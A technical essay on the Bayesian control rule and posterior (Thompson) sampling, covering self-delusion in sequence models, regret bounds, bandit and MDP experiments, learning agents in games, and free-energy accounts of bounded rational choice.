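Acting can even provide evidence that watching cannot. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, a device has a green light and a red light, and either green controls red or red controls green. The controlling light is on half the time, and the other light matches it three times out of four. Seeing both lights on is equally likely under the two hypotheses, so each keeps its probability of 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent switches the green light on itself and then sees that the red light is on. The red light had a 3/4 probability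 of being on if green controls red, but only 1/2 if red controls green. The probability that green controls red therefore rises to 0.6.

The calculation depends on knowing what causes what. If a stagehand puts a prize in whichever box the player names, then naming box 1 does reveal where the prize is. Ortega and Braun assume that the environment precedes the actions, so an action can't affect which environment is the true one.

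An SEU agent that follows a single deterministic policy doesn't need the distinction, because its policy gives each of its actions a probability of 1 in every environment, so the action factors cancel. The problem arises when the agent draws its actions from several policies for different environments.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, simulated both ways of updating. One environment returned a 1 with probability 0.6, and its tailored policy chose action 1 with probability 0.9. The other environment and its policy swapped the 0s and 1s. An agent that counts its own actions as evidence raises its belief in the first environment from 0.5 to 0.9 after taking action 1 once, and then observing a 0 lowers that belief only to 0.86. In the simulations, this agent sometimes settled permanently on the wrong environment, while the agent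 that followed the control rule always settled on the right one.

### The same mistake in sequence models

Sequence models learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that these models can wrongly treat their own outputs as evidence when they are used to choose actions as well as to predict. The paper calls these errors "delusions".

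The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize, which is correct as long as the expert is choosing. When the model chooses without knowing where the prize is, it opens a box at random and still predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

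In a second example, the model imitates a noisy expert at a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model counts its own pull of an arm as evidence, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is best, compared with any other arm, by 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of only 3, so the model ends up more confident in the arm than it was before the pull.

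Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it stuck to the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and was rewarded only 5 times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first, and in all three runs it pulled the best arm at least four times in the last five rounds. Three runs are only an illustration, but the odds explain why the difference arises.

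For a language model, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. People who write about what is on a menu have usually seen it, so their statements are good evidence. A model that learns this from human text will also treat its own guesses as good evidence. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation already reveals what the writer would have known.

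Conditioning on success causes a similar error. Some methods condition a sequence model on an agent having achieved a certain goal, then take the actions the model predicts for that agent. Suppose the traveller conditions on having a good meal at the new restaurant. This raises the probability that the restaurant is the good kind from 0.5 to 0.82, although the traveller hasn't eaten there yet.

Ortega and colleagues propose fixing the problem during training, with an expert who knows the hidden facts. The model picks its own action and continues from there. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's action. The model learns to treat its own past actions as interventions, because it produced them without access to the hidden facts.

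This method needs more than recordings of experts. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a situation with different hidden facts. More data does not solve this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proposes measuring the delusion by the KL divergence between the policy of an expert who sees the hidden state and the policy of a model that doesn't. In the box example it is 1 bit, because the expert is certain which box to open and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. The paper argues that training on recordings is still a good start, because they can supply the large amount of data a model needs to learn the rules of a game or the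 grammar of a language. A little further training on the model's own interactions can then remove the delusion. This makes the problem less serious in practice, unless the model can never interact during training.

### When an agent's choice does tell it something

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that treat their own actions as evidence. Each agent holds beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. So if the environment contains similar agents, each agent's actions are evidence about what the others will do.

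Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention keeps its beliefs about the other copy fixed, whatever it chooses. Defecting is then better by at least 1, so both copies defect and get 1. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects the other copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

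The first way of choosing follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. The second follows evidential decision theory, which ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Meulemans and colleagues defend the second for agents that are part of the world they reason about, though they acknowledge the first is more orthodox.

The delusion in the box example is still an error. It arises because the model describes the agent as an expert who knows where the prize is. If the model accurately described the agent as opening each box with probability 1/2, wherever the prize is, then opening box 1 would be no evidence about the prize's location, even for an agent that conditions on its own actions.

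The two approaches differ when the agent and its environment have something in common, such as the same program. Treating actions as interventions then discards information. There is no such link for a doctor testing drugs or a robot in a maze, so treating actions as interventions loses nothing. The convergence results of Meulemans and colleagues also depend on a demanding condition, that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it.

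### Averaging before or after maximising

Ortega and Braun contrast their approach with SEU using two formulas. In both, E[U | θ, π] is the expected utility of policy π in environment θ.

(a) max_π Σ_θ P(θ) · E[U | θ, π]

(b) Σ_θ P(θ) · max_π E[U | θ, π]

An SEU agent uses formula (a), so it averages and then maximises. In formula (b), the maximisation comes first, separately for each environment. A sampling agent follows the order in (b), because it samples one environment and then does what is best there.

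For one toss of the coin, (a) gives 0.55 and (b) gives 0.85, but the sampling agent doesn't earn 0.85. Formula (b) uses the same θ to choose the guess and to toss the coin, so it describes someone who is told which coin is in play. The sampling agent draws one coin in its imagination while the real coin may be the other one. Its expected utility is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_θ′ P(θ′) · E[U | θ, b(θ′)]

where θ is the real coin and θ′ is the drawn one. If the agent draws the 0.9 coin, it guesses heads and is right with probability 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the real coin. If it draws the 0.2 coin, it guesses tails and is right with probability 0.1 or 0.8. All four combinations are equally likely, so the average is 0.50.

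| Agent | One toss | Two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Is told which coin is in play | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Maximises SEU | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| Draws a coin before each guess | 0.50 | 1.17 |

The sampling agent learns from the first toss, but it then guesses the second correctly with probability 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the SEU agent. In this game, the agent sees the toss whatever it guesses, so varying its guesses brings no extra information. Sampling can make up for its lower accuracy only in problems like Thompson's, where the agent's choice affects what it learns.

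Ortega and Braun describe the sampling agent as optimal with respect to its random beliefs. They compare it to a player in John Harsanyi's Bayesian games, where chance first assigns each player a type and the players then choose optimally given their types. The comparison is limited because a player really has the type it is assigned, while the agent may be facing a different coin from the one it drew.

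### What the rule optimises

Ortega and Braun call the control rule optimal under the constraint of policy uncertainty, using relative entropy (KL divergence) as the criterion. They do not claim that it maximises SEU, and they say explicitly that it is not Bayes-optimal.

Imagine a designer who has a tailored agent for each possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. The designer wants to build one agent that behaves as much as possible like the right tailored agent. For a single decision, let π_θ(a) be the probability that the tailored agent for θ takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the new agent takes it. The designer minimises the average divergence:

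Σ_θ P(θ) · KL(π_θ ‖ Q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_a π_θ(a) · log [π_θ(a) / Q(a)]

Only the part that contains Q can change. It equals −Σ_a m(a) log Q(a), where m(a) = Σ_θ P(θ) π_θ(a) is the average of the tailored policies, and it is smallest when Q equals m. The best agent by this standard therefore does what sampling does, taking each action with the average probability that the tailored agents give it.

The full criterion adds up these divergences over all time steps and includes the agent's predictions of its observations. Ortega and Braun proved that the control rule is the only solution if past actions count as interventions. If they count as ordinary evidence, the solution is the agent that deludes itself.

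In the coin game, an agent that guesses heads half the time has an average divergence of 1 bit. If it guesses heads 90% of the time, the divergence rises to about 1.74 bits. If it always guesses heads, as SEU recommends, the divergence is infinite, because it never guesses tails, as the agent tailored to the 0.2 coin would. The SEU choice wins more often, but it is the worst possible choice by this criterion.

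The criterion also doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose a correct guess of tails pays 5 instead of 1. Heads is still the better guess for the 0.9 coin (an average payoff of 0.9 against 0.5), and tails is still better for the 0.2 coin, so the tailored policies don't change. The sampling agent therefore still guesses heads half the time and earns 1.40 on average, while an SEU agent always guesses tails and earns 2.25.

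The main argument for the criterion is that it already justifies Bayesian prediction. For an agent that only observes, the Bayesian mixture is the predictor with the lowest average divergence from the true environment, and Ortega and Braun extend this standard from predictions to actions. A predictor's task is to match the true probabilities, but an agent that cares about utility has no obvious reason to match the behaviour of tailored agents if another policy would yield more utility. The proof therefore shows which rule follows from the criterion, not that an agent should adopt the criterion. Ortega and Braun write that one can see the rule either as a principled method with a new standard of optimality or as a heuristic approximation to Bayes-optimal control.

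### What sampling saves and what it still needs

The rule's practical advantage is that it avoids planning over future beliefs. In an unknown MDP, a sampling agent draws one complete set of transition probabilities and solves the resulting MDP as if it were the true one. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, this takes about 5 million multiplications, the same as for a known MDP. Even if the agent draws and solves a new MDP at every step, the total is only about 130 million, because the remaining horizon gets shorter.

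In practice, the agent can also wait to solve each environment until it draws it, so it has to solve at most 50 here, even though the theory assumes a solved policy for every environment. An SEU agent, by contrast, has to do most of its planning before its first action.

Sampling can save time even in bandit problems, where Gittins indices already make the exact solution much easier to compute. For a bandit with ten arms, Ortega and Braun needed several hours to compute the indices up to a horizon of 1,300 steps, while the control rule needed no computation in advance. The agent only has to count each arm's successes and failures, draw a success rate for each arm from the corresponding distribution, and pull the arm with the highest draw.

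Ortega and Braun also describe a version for MDPs that doesn't solve any MDP explicitly. The agent draws the long-run value of each action in each state, rather than transition probabilities, and takes the action with the highest value in its current state. The Bellman equation links these values to the rewards the agent should receive, so the agent can update its beliefs about them directly from experience. This replaces planning with inference, but the inference is approximate. For example, it assumes that the differences between expected and actual rewards follow a normal distribution.

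Sampling saves little or no computation if each candidate environment is itself hard to solve. If the candidates are POMDPs, the agent would have to solve a PSPACE-complete problem for every draw. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that computing the tailored policies is often intractable. Updating the beliefs and drawing from them can be intractable too.

The agent still needs a prior. It never draws an environment with a prior probability of zero, so it can find the best policy for that environment only if the policy is also best for another candidate. For example, if the coin's true probability of heads is 0.55, then after 1,000 tosses a sampling agent would almost certainly draw the 0.2 coin and guess tails, as the SEU agent does.

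## How well sampled policies learn, and where they fail

A sampling agent acts as if a randomly drawn environment were the true one, so at first it will often do the wrong thing. It recovers only if its draws eventually settle on environments that call for the right policy. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, proved that this happens under certain conditions when the agent has finitely many candidate environments and one of them is the true one. The probability it gives to each action then converges to that action's probability under the policy tailored to the true environment.

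The proof tracks how evidence builds up against each wrong candidate. Each observation adds to this evidence the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the true environment gave it and the probability that the wrong candidate gave it. In the coin game, if the true probability of heads is 0.9, each toss adds about 1.15 on average to the evidence against the 0.2 coin. After ten average tosses, the odds against that coin are about 95,000 to 1.

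In the coin game, the agent gets this evidence whatever it guesses. But a traveller who always eats at the familiar restaurant gets no evidence about the new one, so Ortega and Braun need two further conditions.

The first is boundedness, which requires the evidence to stay within a fixed distance of its average, with high probability, however long the agent follows any one candidate's policy. This keeps the probability of the true environment from falling towards zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and trying its policy. Ortega and Braun describe this as a form of ergodicity, which lets the agent recover from its early mistakes.

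Taken literally, boundedness is a very strict condition. In the coin game, the evidence after n tosses typically differs from its average by about 1.1 × √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The agent learns anyway, because the average grows in proportion to n and soon outweighs these fluctuations. In 2013, Ortega and Braun themselves called the condition restrictive and wrote that most real problems would need a weaker one.

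The second condition, consistency, requires a candidate to recommend the same policy as the true environment if the two make the same predictions for as long as the agent follows that policy. Otherwise, the agent might switch between two policies forever without any evidence to decide between them.

This condition excludes even the traveller's problem. If the new restaurant is bad, the right policy is to stay with the familiar place, where both candidates predict the same meals. But under the candidate in which the new restaurant is good, the best policy is to eat there. Sampling still solves this problem, because whenever the traveller draws that candidate, they eat at the new restaurant and get evidence against the candidate. So the two conditions are sufficient for learning but not necessary.

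### The first experiments

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes*, tested the version of their rule that draws action values instead of whole MDPs. They compared it with R-learning, which keeps a single estimate of each action's value and has a setting for how much it explores.

One test was a 7 × 7 grid in which moves went as intended 90% of the time. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.5 and moved the agent to a random square. Crossing one of several one-way barriers gave a reward of 1. The barriers formed cups that the agent could enter from any side but leave only through the bottom, so it could keep collecting small rewards by crossing barriers repeatedly and never learn the better route to the goal.

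Averaged over ten runs, the sampling controller ended with a reward of 0.358 per step. R-learning reached 0.306 with moderate exploration and 0.205 with less, and Ortega and Braun reported 0.231 with much more. R-learning improved faster at first, and the sampling controller overtook it only after about 125,000 steps. In a single run on a larger grid, the controller's rewards suddenly began to rise faster after about 300,000 steps, presumably because it had been repeating an inferior route until then.

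The other test used 60 randomly generated MDPs with five actions each, half with 10 states and half with 20. Each run lasted 60,000 steps, and the table shows the average reward at the end.

| Method | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, computed from the true MDP | 0.711 | 0.691 |
| Sampling controller | 0.700 | 0.674 |
| R-learning | 0.606 | 0.568 |

The sampling controller earned about 98% of the optimum and R-learning between 82% and 85%. These problems were forgiving, though, because every state could follow every other, so no mistake was permanent, and the agent had at least 600 steps for each state-action pair. Ortega and Braun also tried only one exploration setting for R-learning here.

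Another experiment compared sampled policies with Gittins indices on ten-armed bandits, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. Both methods earned essentially the same average reward by the end, but the Gittins indices did significantly better early on. A simpler method, which usually pulled the arm with the best record and occasionally a random one, chose the best arm only about 60% of the time.

### What happens when the agent redraws too often

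Drawing a new environment at every step can make learning exponentially slower. In an example from Ortega and Braun, an agent has two actions, A and B, and is in one of two equally likely environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward only after taking A k times in a row, and any B sends it back to the start. In the second, A and B swap roles. The agent can't see its progress, because that would reveal which environment it is in after its first move.

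An agent that plans ahead takes action A k times. If a reward arrives, the agent is in the first environment, and if not, it is in the second.

The sampling agent sees no reward in either environment until it has taken the same action k times in a row. Until then its beliefs stay at 0.5 each, so every new draw is like the toss of a fair coin. A fair coin takes 2^k − 1 tosses on average to produce k identical results in a row. For k = 10, the sampling agent therefore needs 1,023 steps on average, while the planning agent needs 10. For k = 20, the sampling agent needs about a million. Repeating either action k times would be a good test, but the agent draws again at every step and usually switches actions before it finishes.

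Keeping each draw for k steps fixes this. The agent then takes the same action k times from the start and learns which environment it is in as quickly as the planning agent does.

Ortega and Braun point out that this can fail too if the environment changes. Suppose the required number of identical actions at step t is 10√t. An agent that takes A from the start catches up with this requirement at step 100. An agent that redraws at every step has less than a 1 in 10^29 chance of ever catching up. Keeping each draw for 10 steps raises the chance to only about 0.3%, because the agent still needs at least ten identical draws in a row. This number keeps rising, so if the agent doesn't catch up early, it probably never will.

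Some ways of keeping draws for longer work in the example. An agent that keeps its first draw for 100 steps succeeds, and one that doubles the time it keeps each new draw succeeds in fewer than 500 steps. But if the next few observations show that the drawn environment is the wrong one, an agent that keeps its draw for longer goes on following the wrong policy until the time is up.

### How much reward the agent loses while learning

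The usual measure of how fast an agent learns is its total expected regret over T steps. In the coin game, the sampling agent's regret is 0.35 after one toss and 0.53 after two. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T means an average loss of 0.1 per step over 100 steps and 0.01 over 10,000.

In 2013, Ortega and Braun described the regret of their method as an open problem. In the same year, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a bound for unknown MDPs that restart after every τ steps. Their agent draws a new MDP only at the start of each of these episodes and follows the policy for it until the episode ends. Malcolm Strens had proposed this method in 2000, but without a guarantee. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1,

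expected regret ≤ constant × τ · S · √(A · T · log(SAT))

The proof uses the fact that, if the true MDP comes from the agent's prior, the true and drawn MDPs have the same probability distribution given the data so far. The best possible reward in the true MDP therefore equals, on average, the reward that the agent's policy would earn in the drawn MDP. So the agent's average regret is the difference between what its policy would earn in the drawn MDP and what it earns in the true one. In the coin game, the regret is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35.

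This helps because the agent never finds out what the best policy would have earned, but it does collect data about the policy it follows. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that most such proofs split regret into two parts, one of which averages zero by this symmetry. The other part comes from errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy, and these errors shrink as the agent revisits the same states and actions.

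For 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the bound is about 200√T, leaving out constants and logarithms. An agent can't lose more than T in total, so the bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds 40,000. Osband and Van Roy's *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improved the bound to τ√(SAT), which lowers the threshold to 4,000.

Most earlier algorithms with guarantees assumed that the environment was as rewarding as the data allowed. This optimism made unfamiliar actions attractive. Osband and colleagues argue that practical optimistic algorithms often explore too much, because they allow for the worst estimation error in every state and action at once. Posterior sampling requires solving only one MDP per episode, and in their simulations it clearly outperformed UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar regret bound.

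These bounds hold on average over MDPs drawn from the prior. For a particular MDP with prior probability w, the regret can be up to 1/w times the bound, by the same averaging argument as for the Bayes-optimal policy. With w = 0.001, the bound of 200√T becomes 200,000√T, which guarantees nothing for the first 40 billion steps. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the average can hide difficult MDPs in which posterior sampling learns slowly. Later algorithms, such as OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI, add some optimism and achieve tight worst-case bounds.

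### Environments that never restart

Many environments have no episodes, so the agent has to decide how long to keep a draw. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the total discounted weight remains. With ε = 0.01, this is 44 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 steps for 0.99. The paper's agent gradually lowers ε, so it keeps draws for longer over time.

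The agent's expected discounted reward provably converges on average to the best still attainable from its current position. This holds for any countable set of environments that includes the true one, even if the environments are partially observable or allow permanent mistakes.

An agent repeatedly draws any candidate environment that keeps a substantial probability, and each time follows that candidate's policy for a whole effective horizon. If the candidate predicted the results of its policy badly, it would soon lose probability. The agent also keeps drawing the true environment and following the truly best policy, so a surviving candidate must predict the results of that policy well too. If the candidate were true, its policy would be at least as good as the truly best one. Since its predictions for both policies are nearly right, its policy must really be almost as good as the best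 one.

This theorem doesn't require boundedness or consistency, which Leike and colleagues call "arguably quite strong" assumptions, and it allows infinitely many candidates. But it gives no rate of convergence, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large sets of environments.

Like the guarantee for BayesExp, the theorem compares the agent only with what is still attainable, so an agent in a permanent trap can satisfy it. In the example with the safe and the risky option, a sampling agent that gives the bad case a probability of 0.999 still draws the good case once in every 1,000 draws on average. It then gives up 0.5 per step to take the risky option, which has an expected value of 0.001 under its own beliefs.

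Because of traps like this, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T) in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that Thompson sampling achieves it in recoverable environments, where an agent that has acted badly can eventually reach a position about as good as if it had acted well. Leike and colleagues' proof also requires minor assumptions about discounting.

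### Actions that are only useful for learning

Sampling also never selects actions whose only benefit is information. A doctor who draws one possible disease at random and acts as if the patient had it will never order a diagnostic test, however cheap and accurate, because treating a known disease is better than testing for it.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy gave an extreme example in 2014. One of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, but an additional arm gives a small reward that reveals which arm is the good one. This revealing arm is never the best choice for someone who already knows which arm is good, so a sampling agent never pulls it. The agent tries the other arms one at a time and gets nothing 49.5 times on average before it finds the good one. Pulling the revealing arm once would have given up less than 1 unit of reward.

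Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling to correct this. For each possible way of choosing an action, the agent calculates the expected regret and the expected information about which action is best. It then uses the one with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to expected information. In the example, it pulls the revealing arm first. But estimating how much information each action would provide usually takes much more computation than drawing one environment.

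### How much a bad prior costs

For a bandit with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy also proved that a sampling agent's regret over T pulls, averaged over its prior, is at most √(½ · K · H · T). Here H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which arm is best. It measures policy uncertainty, because it is higher when those beliefs are more spread out. With ten arms and 1,000 pulls, the bound is about 107 if the agent initially considers every arm equally likely to be best. It falls to about 52 if the agent gives one arm a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others.

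That improvement is real only if the agent's confidence is justified. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2016), Che-Yu Liu and Lihong Li studied a simple type of bandit and found that the worst-case regret over T pulls depends on p, the prior probability of the true model. It is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, the regret after 10,000 pulls is about 1,000 for p = 0.01 and about 10 for p = 0.99. When p is small, making it a hundred times smaller multiplies the regret by ten, which is less than the factor of a hundred expected from the general averaging argument.

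Max Simchowitz and colleagues (2021) studied agents that face many tasks from the same source, such as a hospital that tests one pair of drugs after another. They compared a sampling agent whose prior is slightly wrong with one whose prior matches the real distribution of tasks. If the probabilities the two priors give to any event differ by at most ε, the agents' expected total rewards over T steps differ by at most about T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because an early draw that goes wrong can affect all later steps.

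With ε = 0.001, the bound is 2.5 for a task of 50 steps, where the maximum reward is 50. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, which equals the maximum reward and so guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. An error in the prior is therefore provably harmless only if it is much smaller than 1/T.

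### Two sampling agents playing each other

All these results assume that the agent's candidates include the true environment. This condition is hard to meet if the environment contains another agent that is also learning. Ortega and Braun simulated this with matching pennies, a game in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to choose heads with probability 0.5.

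Each simulated agent treated the other as a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads, and initially considered every probability equally likely. In each round, it drew one probability from its beliefs and chose the best response. For example, if player 2 has played heads once, player 1's draw has a 0.75 chance of being above 0.5, in which case player 1 plays heads. In the published run, both agents' average beliefs approached 0.5.

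Ortega and Braun also argued mathematically that two sampling agents settle into an equilibrium, but their argument assumes that each agent already places almost all its probability on that equilibrium. The simulated agents started with a uniform prior, which gives the exact value 0.5 a probability of zero.

Average beliefs close to 0.5 don't imply that the agents are playing the equilibrium strategy, either. Suppose player 2 has played 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, a normal imbalance for a fair coin. Player 1's average belief is 0.505, but its beliefs are so concentrated that about 84% of its draws are above 0.5. It therefore plays heads with about 84% probability in the next round, and an opponent who realised this could exploit it.

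A similar gap between average and current behaviour appears with other learning rules. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they can cycle forever in other games. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras (2018) analysed multiplicative weights, a rule with the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule. When players use it in zero-sum games like matching pennies, their current strategies move away from the equilibrium, even though their average play stays close to it.

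Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband found in 2021 that Thompson sampling can fail badly in zero-sum games if the agent also has to learn the payoffs. In 2016, however, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein had proved that agents based on Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria if each agent's prior includes the policies that the other agents actually follow, including how they learn. They constructed such a prior using a theoretical device that real computers can only approximate.

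### Sampling with language models

Outside small MDPs, posterior sampling needs a way to represent beliefs about a complicated environment, draw a possible environment from them, and find a good policy for it. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Dilip Arumugam and Thomas Griffiths used language models for these three steps. One model maintains a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. Another proposes a specific environment that fits this description. A third chooses the actions that would be best in that environment. The agent keeps the same proposed environment for a whole episode.

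Arumugam and Griffiths reported that this agent was considerably more effective than other language-model agents on tasks that require careful exploration. Most of those agents leave the exploration strategy to the model, while this one specifies the algorithm the model should carry out.

The regret bounds aren't guaranteed to hold when a language model proposes the environments, because they assume exact Bayesian updates, draws that match the agent's beliefs, and an optimal policy for each drawn environment. A language model may violate all three assumptions. For example, if it always proposes the most plausible environment instead of sampling environments in proportion to their probabilities, the agent treats its best guess as certain and may never discover that the guess is wrong.

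## Choosing a policy when search itself has a cost

Thompson sampling still requires the agent to find the best policy for each environment it draws, but doesn't count that work as a cost. The natural fix is to subtract the cost of thinking from utility. If U(π) is the expected utility of policy π and C(π) is the cost of evaluating it, the agent should choose the policy with the highest U(π) − C(π). For example, a driver shouldn't spend ten minutes looking for a route that saves five. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of this idea in 1971. Computer scientists call it metareasoning.

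Ortega and colleagues object that this only replaces one maximisation with another. If we write U′(π) for U(π) − C(π), the agent has to find the policy with the highest U′(π), and the formula leaves out the cost of this search. Subtracting that cost gives a third problem, and so on without end. Each new problem is also usually harder than the one before. The driver would have to work out how much time each possible amount of planning would save, which is harder than finding a route.

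Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accept both points but note that rough metareasoning works well in practice. A chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move found so far when its time runs out. Deciding whether to continue takes so little computation that the program can ignore it. Nobody has shown that such rules are the best possible, but a program can use them without solving the problem they approximate.

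Bounded optimality moves the maximisation from the agent to its designer. The designer looks for the program with the highest expected utility among all those a given machine can run. A program's expected utility already takes into account the time it spends calculating, because the world keeps changing while it calculates. The agent runs the chosen program, so it never has to work out whether more reasoning is worth the time.

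In a small example, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline will probably arrive before it finishes. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses. In that simulation, a sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware.

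These agents only had to choose the order of a few procedures, but a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs for the designer to search. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. Bounded optimality is a sensible definition of success for a limited agent, but the designer still has a large search to do and needs a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face.

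### A price for search

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress differently. Their agent searches for a good policy until its resources run out, then uses what it has found, without weighing the cost of thinking. To an observer, its choice looks like a compromise between utility and effort, and the theory describes that compromise.

The theory first needs a measure of effort. Suppose an agent draws candidates at random until one of them meets its target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent inspects 1/p candidates on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost of such a search to depend continuously on p alone and to rise as p falls. They also require costs to add up over stages, so that narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a hundredth of that tenth, costs as much in total as narrowing them to a thousandth at once. Only a logarithm turns products into sums in this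 way, so

cost of search = (1/α) × ln(1/p) = (1/α) × ln(expected number of candidates inspected)

The inverse temperature α converts search effort into units of utility. At α = 10, a search that takes 20 draws on average lowers net utility by 0.30, and one that takes 400 draws lowers it by 0.60.

This charge is odd for a random search. The longer search takes 20 times as much computing time and electricity, but the charge only doubles. A logarithmic charge would suit a search that can discard a fixed share of the options at each step, such as looking up a name in an alphabetical list. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their measure relates to time and memory, the usual measures in computer science.

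### From search cost to free energy

An agent that can't afford to insist on the best policy has to accept some inferior ones. Let P₀(π) be the probability that a draw produces policy π, and a(π) the probability that the agent accepts π once it has drawn it. A single draw then succeeds with probability

p = Σ_π P₀(π) · a(π)

and the agent ends up with policy π with probability P(π) = P₀(π) · a(π) / p. Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives ln p = ln a(π) − ln[P(π)/P₀(π)]. This equation holds for every policy the agent might accept, so it also holds on average over P:

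ln p = Σ_π P(π) · ln a(π) − KL(P‖P₀)

The KL divergence appears because the agent doesn't know in advance which policy the search will produce.

The next step connects acceptance to utility. Ortega and colleagues assume that equal differences in utility correspond to equal ratios of acceptance probabilities, so that U(π) = (1/α) · ln a(π) plus a constant. Substituting this and dividing by α turns the right-hand side, apart from the constant, into the free energy:

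F(P) = Σ_π P(π) · U(π) − (1/α) · KL(P‖P₀)

The left-hand side now equals the negative of the search cost. For given utilities, the distribution with the highest free energy is therefore the one that takes the least search to reach. The term "free energy" comes from physics, where a similar formula combines energy and entropy.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about acceptance. Ortega and colleagues treat it as a definition of utility, following the economists' idea that choices reveal preferences. If an agent tends to choose one option over another, it values the chosen option more. Someone who already has a utility function, such as the number of patients who recover, has no obvious reason to think acceptance probabilities must satisfy this assumption.

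*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) handles such cases more directly. It starts with an ordinary utility function and limits how far the agent's distribution may move from its starting distribution, measured by KL divergence. Maximising expected utility under this limit leads to the same free energy, where 1/α is the rate at which expected utility rises as the limit is loosened. This approach needs no special definition of utility, but it still relies on KL divergence being the right measure of the agent's limited resource.

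### How the best distribution weights each policy

The distribution with the highest free energy multiplies each policy's starting probability by an exponential function of its utility:

P*(π) = P₀(π) · e^(αU(π)) / Z, where Z = Σ_π P₀(π) · e^(αU(π))

To see why, solve this formula for U(π) and substitute the result into the free energy. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

F(P) = (1/α) · ln Z − (1/α) · KL(P‖P*)

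The first term doesn't depend on P. For positive α, the second term lowers the free energy unless P equals P*, because a KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore (1/α) · ln Z, the value the agent places on the whole decision.

For a single toss in the coin game, guessing heads has an expected utility of 0.55 and guessing tails 0.45. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each guess, it then guesses heads with probability 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. At α = 10, its expected utility is 0.523 and the search penalty is 0.011.

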